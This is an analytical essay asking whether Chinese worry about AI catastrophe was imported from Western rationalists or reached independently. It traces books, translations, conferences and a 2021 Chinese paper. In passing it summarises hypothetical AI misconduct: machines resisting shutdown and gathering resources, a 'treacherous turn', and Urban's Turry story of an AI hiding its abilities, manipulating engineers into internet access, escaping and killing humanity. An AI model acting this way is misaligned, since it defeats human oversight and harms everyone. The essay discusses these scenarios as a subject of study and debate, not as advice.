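# Whether worry about AI catastrophe outside the West came from Western rationalists or arose independently

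## The question, the Western rationalists and the ways to trace an idea

Catastrophe worry is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. It is commonly called "AI doom". Its best-known advocates live in California and England, where a small circle of philosophers, programmers and writers began to argue for it around 2000. Elsewhere, the opinions of scientists, officials and citizens vary a good deal, both between countries and within them. Where people elsewhere share the belief, there are two basic explanations. One is diffusion, in which an idea spreads from one group to another through texts, people, money or institutions. The other is independent arrival, in which a group reaches the idea without having received it from another.

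The question is hardest to answer for China. In 2023 Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and other senior Chinese scientists have since spoken of existential risks. They describe the danger in much the same words as worried engineers in San Francisco. But many people in China find such warnings remote and distinctly Western, according to the New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

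The scientists' statements appear together in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI is one of the founding institutions of Western concern about AI catastrophe, and it picked quotations that show Chinese willingness to cooperate. The memo is good evidence that the statements exist but no evidence of how common such views are among Chinese scientists. The two reports can therefore both be right, because they concern different people.

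### The Western rationalists

"Western rationalists" here means the community around the web forum LessWrong, MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's former institute at Oxford. It also includes the overlapping effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. The term is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz.

The group grew out of the Extropians, an online community of the 1990s whose members hoped that technology would lengthen life and enlarge the mind. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Ough follows several of them to Oxford. Members included Bostrom, a Swede trained in philosophy, physics and neuroscience, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who left high school to teach himself and whose early excitement about AI later turned to terror. Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000. Bostrom was writing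 about "existential risks" by 2001. In 2005, a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford paid for his Future of Humanity Institute, which lasted until April 2024.

Yudkowsky wrote the community's founding texts, a series of blog posts called the Sequences, between 2006 and 2009, and opened LessWrong in 2009. That year Toby Ord, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, met Will MacAskill, then a student, and they started a charity whose members give away a tenth of their income. Effective altruism grew out of that meeting and later supplied much of the money for work on AI risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to general readers. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarizes MIRI's position.

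Researchers disagree about how far the group extends. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They find it at work in web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and note that its members now hold posts across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a wider, looser network that has LessWrong as one of many hubs and also includes people who want AI development to go faster.

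The answer depends partly on who counts as a rationalist. If everyone who works on AI safety does, then any Chinese scientist who has met a Western safety researcher has met a rationalist, and the diffusion explanation is almost impossible to disprove. The narrow definition makes it testable. Influence is also hard to trace, because people who pick up an idea from a blog or over dinner often don't cite it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities.

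### The argument in four steps

The rationalists' case starts from a definition of intelligence as skill at reaching goals. This skill does not determine which goals a machine has, so a very capable machine could pursue an aim that any human would find pointless. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis, after the geometrical term for lines at right angles, because a machine's position on one line does not determine its position on the other.

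The next claim is that, whatever a machine's goal, it can usually achieve more of it with more computing power, energy and money, and none of it once it is switched off. A competent machine therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set this out in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). It is usually called instrumental convergence, because very different goals call for the same means.

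The third step concerns speed. A machine good enough at AI research could improve its own design, the improved version could do so again, and capability might jump. Bostrom calls the starting point a "seed" AI and the result an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for readers of LessWrong, explains why the pace matters. In its example of a slow takeoff, people have fifty years alongside machines of roughly human ability, which is enough time to test them, reprogram them and build institutions. If the machines pass through the human range quickly, most of that time disappears. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were beginning to put this loop into practice by using their most advanced models to train the next ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

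Together, these three claims turn an ordinary mistake into a lethal one. Bostrom's example is an AI told to raise a paperclip factory's output. It improves itself to do this and ends up turning first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip plants. Badly specified programs are common, but they normally do limited harm because someone notices and corrects them. This AI has a reason to prevent the correction, and if its abilities have jumped, it may also have the power. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, except that humans get to make the first move.

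Grba (2025) objects in *Insidious Imaginaries* that there is no reason why software that optimises for a preset goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, and that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would come about. I think the first objection fails on any reading of the book, because Bostrom treats domination as a means to making paperclips, never as the purpose. The second had more force in 2014 than it has now. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) raise what looks like a stronger objection. The orthogonality thesis relies on a thin notion of intelligence, as mere skill in choosing means, but surpassing humans in every field seems to require general intelligence, which ought to include the ability to think about whether a goal is worth having. The usual reply is that a machine could reflect on its goal and still find no motive to change it.

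### Whose attitude, and from which source

"The Chinese view of AI" lumps together scientists, companies, officials and the public, who each learn about AI in their own way. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a review of three prominent researchers' opinions, opens by warning against treating these groups as one. It says that intellectuals help frame Chinese policy and that Chinese companies, though constrained, do not simply carry out orders from Beijing.

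Scientists read English-language papers and travel to conferences, so they are the most likely to have encountered the four-step argument in full. The evidence about companies is harder to interpret. Chinese developers have signed a safety pledge that proposes a system for testing AI models, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw it as a sign of surprising agreement with Western firms about catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes the search for common ground but cautions that it can hide how differently the Communist Party regards AI. A firm might sign such a pledge to please a regulator, even if nobody on its staff worries about extinction.

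An explanation that fits Chinese academics may not fit officials or the public. Officials have their own reasons for concern. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that safety has risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remains tied up with geopolitical competition. The public may have formed its opinion without any philosophy. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) relates Chinese optimism to daily experience of useful AI products and to the enthusiasm of government and industry.

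"The West" needs the same treatment, because the rationalists are only one of three Western sources from which the worry could have come. An older one is computer science. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" came nearer as machines grew more capable. Grba traces the idea of a runaway machine back further, to John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, and then to Jack Good, Turing's wartime colleague, who worked out the idea of an intelligence explosion two decades later. That idea was some thirty-five years old when Yudkowsky founded his institute around it.

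A Chinese engineer who learned the worry from Wiener's books arrived at it independently of the rationalists but not of the West. Wiener would be an older, common source for both the engineer and the rationalists. Any answer to the question of origin therefore needs to specify whom the worry was independent of.

Popular culture is the remaining possible source. A commenter under *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how many ideas in Yudkowsky and Soares's book were missing from *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Dune*. The commenter also suggested that recent progress in AI might have prompted the same public warnings without any safety movement. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also holds that fiction fundamentally shapes what people expect of AI. Fiction does seem to explain the basic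 image of machines turning on their makers. It explains the details less well, since the machines in *The Terminator* fight humanity as an enemy, while the paperclip machine is not hostile to anyone.

Ideas also travel through people outside the group that produced them. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, Stephen Hawking echoed its warning, Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, and Bill Gates recommended it and suggested, during a talk in China, that AI could threaten humanity. A student in Gates's audience could have adopted Bostrom's conclusion without knowing who Bostrom was. The idea would have come indirectly from the rationalists, but the student, asked years later about influences, would sincerely deny having any.

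Famous people who spread the worry draw on several sources, though. In May 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, Hawking and three fellow scientists published an article in *The Independent* prompted by the film *Transcendence*. It cited Good's intelligence explosion and named MIRI and Bostrom's institute among the few places studying the problem. Anyone who began to worry after reading it was influenced by Hollywood, 1960s computer science and the rationalists at once.

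### Four tests of origin

Dates are the obvious place to start, because a later text cannot have caused an earlier one. A Chinese scientist who published the worry before 2000 did not get it from the rationalists, and one who published it before 2014 did not get it from *Superintelligence*. A later date is much weaker evidence, because the scientist could have picked up the idea from the rationalists or reached it alone once machines had become good enough to make it interesting. People also tend to publish ideas years after they first have them.

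Personal and textual contact is often easy to show. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that a day later an influential account on WeChat, the main Chinese messaging platform, had posted a faithful summary for mainland readers. Institutions are linked too. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, has been a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, and that centre began inside Bostrom's institute.

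Contact proves only that an idea could have spread. People who already worry about AI look for others who do, so a friendship or a joint paper may be the effect of a shared belief rather than its cause. The order matters because, if the worry spread through contact, the contact should have come first. It also matters who the contact was. Several senior Chinese scientists wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are academic computer scientists. Whether those three owe their own worry to the rationalists is a separate question.

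Unusual details can be stronger evidence that an idea was borrowed. Scholars who study old manuscripts learn little when two copies agree on the correct text, since each scribe may have got it right. When both copies contain the same strange mistake, one scribe has almost certainly copied the other, or both have copied a third. The thought that a cleverer machine might overpower its makers is like the correct text, because anyone could have it. Paperclips, the word "orthogonality" and Roko's basilisk are like the strange mistake, because two people are very unlikely to come up with them independently. The basilisk, from a LessWrong post of 2010, is a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help to build it.

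Most statements fall somewhere between clear borrowing and clear independence. In a 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, Yi Zeng said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and that many people expect it to compete with humans for resources. The ant comparison is too general to trace to any one source. The point about resources is closer to Omohundro and Bostrom, but it could easily have come from biology. The absence of the rationalists' favorite examples is even weaker evidence of an idea's origin, because translators and celebrities drop them when they pass ideas on. Gates, for instance, made his point without mentioning paperclips.

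The last test is how worry changes over time. Worry that comes from foreign ideas should rise when those ideas arrive, and home-grown worry should follow local accidents or surprising results in local laboratories. A small example comes from September 2026. On 8 September the American outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later the Chinese news site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report on the story, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Chinese attention clearly followed foreign ideas in this case, but a count of headlines would have been a poor measure of agreement, which did not follow, at least among officials. A foreign ministry spokesperson answered the American debate by accusing Washington of "fearmongering", the Los Angeles Times reported.

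Foreign events also make an idea's origin harder to trace. Thorbecke (2026) argued in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a run of AI incidents in the United States had made it harder for China to dismiss the alarm as an American obsession. Suppose a scientist in Shanghai changes her mind after such an incident. Her case is closer to independent arrival because, although the news came from abroad, she learned from a machine's behaviour rather than from a Western philosopher.

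### Galton's problem

Even if scientists in Britain, Japan, India and China all worry about AI catastrophe, the worry could still have spread from California. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute in London. Francis Galton, who was in the chair, asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently. If neighbours had copied one another, Tylor had far fewer independent cases than he had counted.

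Statisticians can calculate how much information is lost when cases are correlated. If every pair among *n* cases has the same correlation *r*, the cases carry only as much information about their average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten countries with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent countries.

Nobody has measured *r* for national attitudes to AI, but it is unlikely to be small. In November 2023 the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. Because they were all approving one text at one meeting, counting each signature as a separate national judgment would repeat Tylor's error. Britain is also a poor independent case because it housed Bostrom's institute for nineteen years. Countries with weak ties to the rationalists are more useful,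 as are cases where someone can trace the ties person by person.

### Why the origin matters

Part of the question's interest is political, because a government that regards a worry as its rival's invention will be slow to make policy on it. An essay from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing examines why warnings of a shared threat have done so little for cooperation, and suggests that defining AI risk may itself have become an arena of international competition.

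The origin of the worry also affects how strongly anyone should believe that the danger is real. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will escape human control, or odds of 1 to 9. An American scientist then studies the question and sounds the alarm. If such a scientist would do so 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, the alarm is three times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. This 3 is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief, the reader multiplies the original odds by this ratio and gets odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

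Now an equally reliable Chinese scientist gives the same warning. If she reached her judgment independently, the reader multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 9, and the probability rises from 25% to 50%. If she only repeated the American, she would have said the same thing whether or not the warning was correct, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 25%.

The reader usually will not know whether she copied her alarm or reached it independently. If there is an even chance that she copied, her alarm has a probability of 80% in the dangerous world (half of 100% plus half of 60%) and 60% in the safe one (half of 100% plus half of 20%). The ratio falls to 1.33 and the probability of the dangerous world comes to about 31%, much nearer to the copied case than to the independent one. Even a one-in-ten chance of copying lowers the probability from the independent case's 50% to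 43%.

Borrowed reassurance should be discounted in the same way as borrowed worry. A citizen who dismisses extinction because newspapers called it American scaremongering has not independently judged AI to be safe. People who avoided the rationalists may still not be independent of each other. If two scientists took the idea from the same film, their agreement is only evidence of the film's influence.

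Borrowing a belief doesn't make it false. Nearly everyone who correctly believes that germs cause disease learned it from a teacher. A person who copies a belief adds no independent testimony for it, but the argument behind it is as strong or weak as before. Testing the argument can restore some of that independence. If a scientist in Beijing reads the argument's four steps in translation and spends a year trying and failing to refute them, her alarm should count for more than if she had only repeated what she read, but for less than if she had never seen the argument.

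## The case that the worry spread from the West

In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a two-part essay about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every field. By February a Chinese translation was going around WeChat under the title "AI Reaches the Singularity: The Strongest Argument, a Trilogy". In June a Chinese computing magazine printed a rebuttal, whose author said that many readers now wondered whether humanity could do anything but wait for death. This sequence supports the view that worry about AI catastrophe reached China from Western rationalists. The case also draws on translated books, a paper for a state academy, open letters and private conferences.

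### A blog post on WeChat

Urban, a politics graduate, wrote for people who had never thought about AI. The second part of his essay on Wait But Why (2015) opens with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to make people immortal. It then turns to the danger, drawing almost all of its material from the rationalists. Of the eight source notes in this half, five cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a sixth cites Yudkowsky. Urban credits Bostrom with the orthogonality thesis, the difference between fast and slow takeoffs, and the "singleton", a first superintelligence that suppresses all its rivals. From Yudkowsky he takes the proposal that a machine should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Bostrom also worked on the expert survey Urban quotes, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

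Urban's central story is the paperclip factory with thank-you notes in place of paperclips. A small company builds a machine called Turry to practise writing one thank-you note. As Turry improves, it hides how clever it has become and talks the engineers into an hour of internet access. It uses the hour to copy itself elsewhere and start building weapons. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry is making huge stacks of notes. Urban labels the stages covert preparation, escape and strike, which are Bostrom's terms. In *Wait But Why*, a June 2015 post on the website of the Future of Life Institute, Guan (2015) recommended the essay as a primer for laypeople. Elon Musk had just given the institute, an American charity, $10 million for work on AI safety.

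The Chinese rebuttal came from William Wang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Wang (2015), in *奇点理论* ("The Singularity Theory"), concluded that the singularity was junk science and said there was no need at all to worry. He argued that speech recognition had trouble with old people, children and regional accents, that machine translation from Chinese into English was mediocre, and that deep learning had achieved no breakthrough in reasoning or planning. He also quoted a colleague's assurance that killer robots' batteries would run out in twenty minutes.

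Wang's article proves that the essay spread beyond the West, but it also shows that a specialist read it and was not persuaded. His technical reasons for not worrying no longer hold, so a reader who agreed with him in 2015 could have become worried later just by watching AI systems improve.

Wang also misjudged where the argument came from. He attacked Kurzweil at length, even for taking 250 pills a day and selling longevity products, but never mentioned Bostrom or Yudkowsky. A Chinese reader who learned of the debate through Wang would have thought the worry came from Kurzweil.

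### Books and famous visitors

Chinese publishers were quick as well. CITIC Press, which belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, published *Superintelligence* in Chinese in 2015. In 2016 it published *The Technological Singularity* by Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics in London, and later added *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell. Another house published *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, in 2018.

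Russell's book had the most prominent Chinese backers. By 2021, Peking University computer scientist Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), had endorsed it. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at one of China's leading AI conferences. The public kept buying such books after ChatGPT made AI famous. *"The Alignment Problem" Wins Xingdu Book Award* (2024), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reports that the American writer Brian Christian won a Chinese prize for his book on how to make machines do what people intend.

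Demand seems to have come before some of these books. China Daily's *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (2016) said that China's technology industry was already hotly discussing such ideas when Shanahan's book appeared. Reading such books also did not always cause alarm. A Hong Kong librarian who introduced a traditional-character edition of Bostrom's *超智慧* ("Superintelligence") admitted never having thought seriously about the question. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose new model came out while the librarian was writing, made it seem less remote.

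Celebrities spread the worry to people who would not read a book about it. Musk and Bill Gates shared a platform on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum, an annual gathering of Asian politicians and business leaders on the island of Hainan. According to Liu's *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (2015), Gates mentioned *Superintelligence* by name. His interviewer was the head of Baidu, China's main search company. Bostrom's institute, FHI, noted the recommendation on its website, along with Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear research, where releasing the energy is easy and containing it is hard. Two years later Stephen Hawking sent a video lecture to a technology conference in Beijing. 知识分子's *霍金最新演讲* (2017), from a Chinese popular science outlet, includes his answers to eight questions from Chinese scientists, investors and members of the public. He told them that powerful AI would be either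 the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

These appearances had some effect on policy writing. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security, translated into English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), traces public concern from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Hawking and Musk in 2017. All the people it names are Western, but none is a rationalist. Asimov was an older, shared source, and Hawking and Musk had taken part of their case from Bostrom.

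### The 2021 paper

The clearest borrowing is in "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", an article by Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and four colleagues, published in June 2021 in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks. Huang and Gao belonged to a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, and an Academy consulting project paid for the work. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts the article among the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers.

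Liu and colleagues trace the risk to three sources: people cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions; algorithms and hardware fail, as when a European rocket was destroyed because its computer could not handle a large number; and a machine that becomes conscious and redesigns itself may stop obeying. While AGI is still in the laboratory, they want researchers to learn to interpret models, limit the machine's actions with explicit rules, monitor it with a system that can interrupt it, and standardise designs and training methods. Their advice for AGI in use comes almost item by item from Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* they cite five times.

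| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|
| Once AI surpasses people it may stop obeying them, a "treacherous turn" | The term comes from chapter 8 |
| Humans are principals and AGI their agent, and good behaviour in early tests cannot prove later reliability | Chapter 9 makes the same comparison and gives the same warning |
| Four ways to choose a machine's motives: direct specification, domesticity, augmentation, indirect normativity | Chapter 9 lists the same four |
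| No table could list the right motive for every situation, so values need a more abstract form | Chapter 12 makes this argument |
| An intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe by default, so humanity should design a controlled one with proper initial foundations | Bostrom asks how to engineer the initial conditions and achieve a "controlled detonation" |

Terms like "domesticity" (giving a machine modest goals) and "indirect normativity" (giving it a procedure for working out what is right) are unusual enough to show copying, which is also acknowledged in the footnotes.

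The paper's contradictions may also come from its source. The review of Chinese scientists criticizes the paper for calling evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give machines human values and then saying, a paragraph later, that repeating human evolution would be extremely difficult. Bostrom's chapter 12 discusses a series of methods and finds fault with most of them. A summary that kept the methods but shortened the objections would contradict itself in this way.

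Unlike the rationalists, the Chinese authors tie loss of control to consciousness. Urban, following Bostrom, told his readers that whether a machine has feelings makes no difference to the danger, because an unconscious Turry would still kill them. The review tries to match the paper's three sources of risk to a Western division of safety research into assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (keeping it reliable under stress) and specification (giving it the right goal). The first two pairs fit, but "uncontrollability of consciousness" is a poor match for specification, since a machine can have the wrong goal without being aware of anything. The emphasis on consciousness probably reflects Huang's research on computers modelled on the brain, which the paper cites repeatedly. He had already written about a machine "superbrain" in January 2015.

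The paper's reference list has 23 entries, 14 of them by Chinese authors or institutions. Most of those 14 deal with brain-like computing, fake videos, rocket failures, high-frequency trading or policy. The three works mainly about making advanced AI safe or beneficial are all Western: Bostrom's book, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 article by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a short 2018 piece by the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua, which the paper cites for its advice not to actively pursue AGI, given various concerns.

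In 2021, the Chinese researchers Liu and colleagues borrowed much less from "Concrete Problems" than from Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. "Concrete Problems" names five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Liu and colleagues used none of these five categories and mentioned the article in only one sentence, as proof that other countries had taken up the subject. They also wrote that China was behind the international frontier on AGI safety and should study foreign discussions more closely.

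Later work also borrows Western ideas. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025), by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University in Shanghai, reviews four scientific answers to catastrophic risk. It begins with "scientist AI", a proposal to build systems that explain the world without acting in it, and "superalignment", OpenAI's name for controlling machines smarter than people. The English abstract attributes the first idea to "Joshua", presumably Yoshua Bengio's first name transliterated into Chinese and back. Yang also notes that many consider Bengio's proposal overly idealistic.

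### Signatures, lectures and dialogues

Some of the contact was personal. By 2022, Brian Tse's consultancy, Concordia AI, had held what it called the first lecture series in China on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. All six speakers it named worked in the West. They included Tegmark, Christian, and two of the researchers who wrote "Concrete Problems", Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. Concordia's staff translated several English works on alignment to advertise the lectures.

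Concordia's leaders also worked in the other direction, from China to the West. Tse and several of his colleagues helped to translate the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues into English. Western readers could then cite it as a sign that China was worried, often without realising how much of it had come from Oxford. Carnegie Council noted in 2024 that Kwan Yee Ng, another of Concordia's leaders, had joined the team writing an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired.

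In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Huang signed it, and two years later he still credited it with delaying GPT-5. The review of Chinese scientists calls this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Yi Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a dean at Tsinghua University.

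Americans drafted both texts, so the signatures show agreement with a Western formulation but not when that agreement began. Huang had been writing about superhuman machines for eight years when the letter reached him. The review also suggests that some Chinese experts may talk about safety to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists, especially those who took up the subject late and have little to say about it. That explanation fits Huang poorly, given his long record.

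The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought such people together. Bengio, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and seeking power. The red line against seeking power recalls Omohundro's argument about instrumental convergence.

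FAR.AI, a safety research group in Berkeley, helped to organise the dialogues. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder in effective altruism. This is an institutional link to the rationalists, though Open Philanthropy's money may not have paid for the meetings. Two of the four conveners were Chinese, and neither Bengio nor Russell belongs to the rationalist community in the narrow sense. The dialogues may have given Chinese scientists a shared vocabulary and some courage, but they probably converted few sceptics, because the organisers invited people who were likely to agree.

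The Future of Life Institute appears at nearly every stage of this history. It promoted Urban's essay in 2015 and organised the letter that Huang signed. One of its founders wrote a book that Liu and colleagues cite, and later lectured for Concordia. Another founder, the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, was a longstanding donor to MIRI. The case that the worry spread from the rationalists is strong if the institute counts as part of their movement. Otherwise, much of the influence came from a wider group of Western scientists and donors who had themselves listened to the rationalists.

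Timing is harder for the diffusion view to explain. Sheehan's article for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that leading Western scientists had been warning of catastrophe for many years, while the big shift in China came in the two years before August 2024. The West was clearly first. But Urban, Bostrom, Gates and Musk had all reached Chinese audiences by the end of March 2015, about eight years before the discussion took off, which Ng dates to the launch of ChatGPT. Defenders of diffusion can fairly answer that the argument was already available and that ChatGPT led people to take it up, but then ChatGPT would be a good part of the reason the worry spread.

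### Sixty-one Chinese articles

The best measurement of the flow of ideas was published in AI Frontiers in May 2026 by Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical. He collected mainland Chinese coverage of four Western essays that expect superintelligence within a few years. "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states could deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines a race between the United States and China. The fourth is Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology".

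Duff found 61 Chinese pieces on four essays. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each had more than twenty, "Situational Awareness" had thirteen and "Superintelligence Strategy" had six. Most of the pieces drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views. He estimates that the first two essays reached over a million readers and the other two hundreds of thousands. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. Commercial technology and finance outlets published most of the pieces. State-affiliated bodies barely took part. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

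In about 52 of the pieces (85%), the writer took no position on the essay's claims. Only 43% mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, although all four essays dwell on it. For Amodei's essay, the share was 18%. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of that essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's version replaced the Party with "large state entities". Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made these changes without orders from the state. Chinese readers of the edited essays still learn that a machine might escape its makers, but they learn much less about which government the author fears.

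The study shows beyond doubt that educated Chinese readers can find the Western argument, but not that they believe it. Duff describes the coverage as sympathetic, but journalists also write neutral summaries of claims that are merely interesting. "Situational Awareness" got a second round of attention about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made a lot of money. View counts may also overstate the number of readers, since one person may click on several articles, and even a million separate readers would be about one in a thousand of China's internet users.

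Duff's sample also could not include home-grown warnings, because he began with four Western essays and looked for their Chinese echoes. Judging how much of the Chinese discussion is imported would require collecting all the Chinese articles on AI catastrophe from the same months and counting how many rely on a foreign source. The earliest of the four essays appeared in 2024, so they cannot explain what Yi Zeng told the Security Council in 2023.

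One episode in the article shows how hard it has become to trace the worry's spread. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk from AI, with the prominent Chinese academics Yi Zeng and Xue Lan among the speakers. A widely republished Chinese commentary then emphasized Sanders's fears, so its readers encountered the worry as an American senator's, even though two Chinese professors had joined the panel to discuss it.

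### How much took root

The most direct challenge to the diffusion view came from LessWrong, the rationalists' own forum. In 2023 the Chinese government issued draft rules for generative AI, and some Western readers took them as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to halt AI development. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous LessWrong user in China, told them that they did not understand the country. Lao Mein said that the rules were ordinary regulation and that people nearby were talking about how much worse Baidu's model was than ChatGPT.

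Lao Mein looked through the Chinese forums for effective altruism, rationality and AI safety. Most members were expatriates or lived outside China, and most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Organisers had been trying to build a Chinese field for more than five years, but there was still no field. Concordia was the only AI safety group of any importance. Lao Mein knew of only one team doing technical alignment work, and its founder was funding it himself.

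The explanation was cultural. Effective altruism struck Chinese people as foreign and even repulsive, and many thought it childish to go to university in order to change the world. They didn't resist AI safety in the same way. People found it interesting, thought about it briefly and forgot it. Colleagues said they might switch to such work if a company paid well. Lao Mein therefore advised dropping the rationalist framing and hiring people, arguing that ten graduates doing technical research in Shanghai would achieve more than ten expatriates building a community in Beijing.

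Other users objected. One complained that the post offered almost no evidence beyond personal impressions. A Chinese reader who had left the country in 2015 replied that China is large and varied, and that an interview about AI safety in the magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had received more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only friendly comments. Lao Mein had begged people not to translate Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, a long work of fan fiction that teaches rationalist habits of thought, but someone pointed out that a translation already existed and had good reviews. Another commenter had written about extinction risk for a Chinese academic newspaper with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The newspaper's editors had made the first contact, after seeing an article of theirs in *Time*.

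Lao Mein also predicted that nothing would change in another five years, which already looks wrong. A Concordia report from May 2024 counted nearly fifteen Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, and eleven research groups that produced a large share of them. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Shanghai AI Laboratory now does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, although some of its other safety research covers more ordinary problems, such as chatbots making false statements. China has also set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The growth came in the way Lao Mein recommended, through paid researchers in established laboratories, with very little rationalist culture.

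Both sides can cite this result. If the rationalists' philosophy, charity and fiction mostly failed to catch on in China while concern about powerful machines grew, perhaps the concern never depended on them. But the concern could also have spread from the West without the rest of rationalist culture. Concordia could introduce a Chinese engineer to the alignment problem without mentioning effective altruism, and the engineer would then sound like someone who had thought of it alone. The fewer Western details come with the idea, the less the test of unusual details can reveal about its origin. The test works well on the 2021 paper because Liu and colleagues kept Bostrom's vocabulary, but nobody has done the same tracing for most of the people who have joined the field since then.

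### Helping an idea to be home-grown

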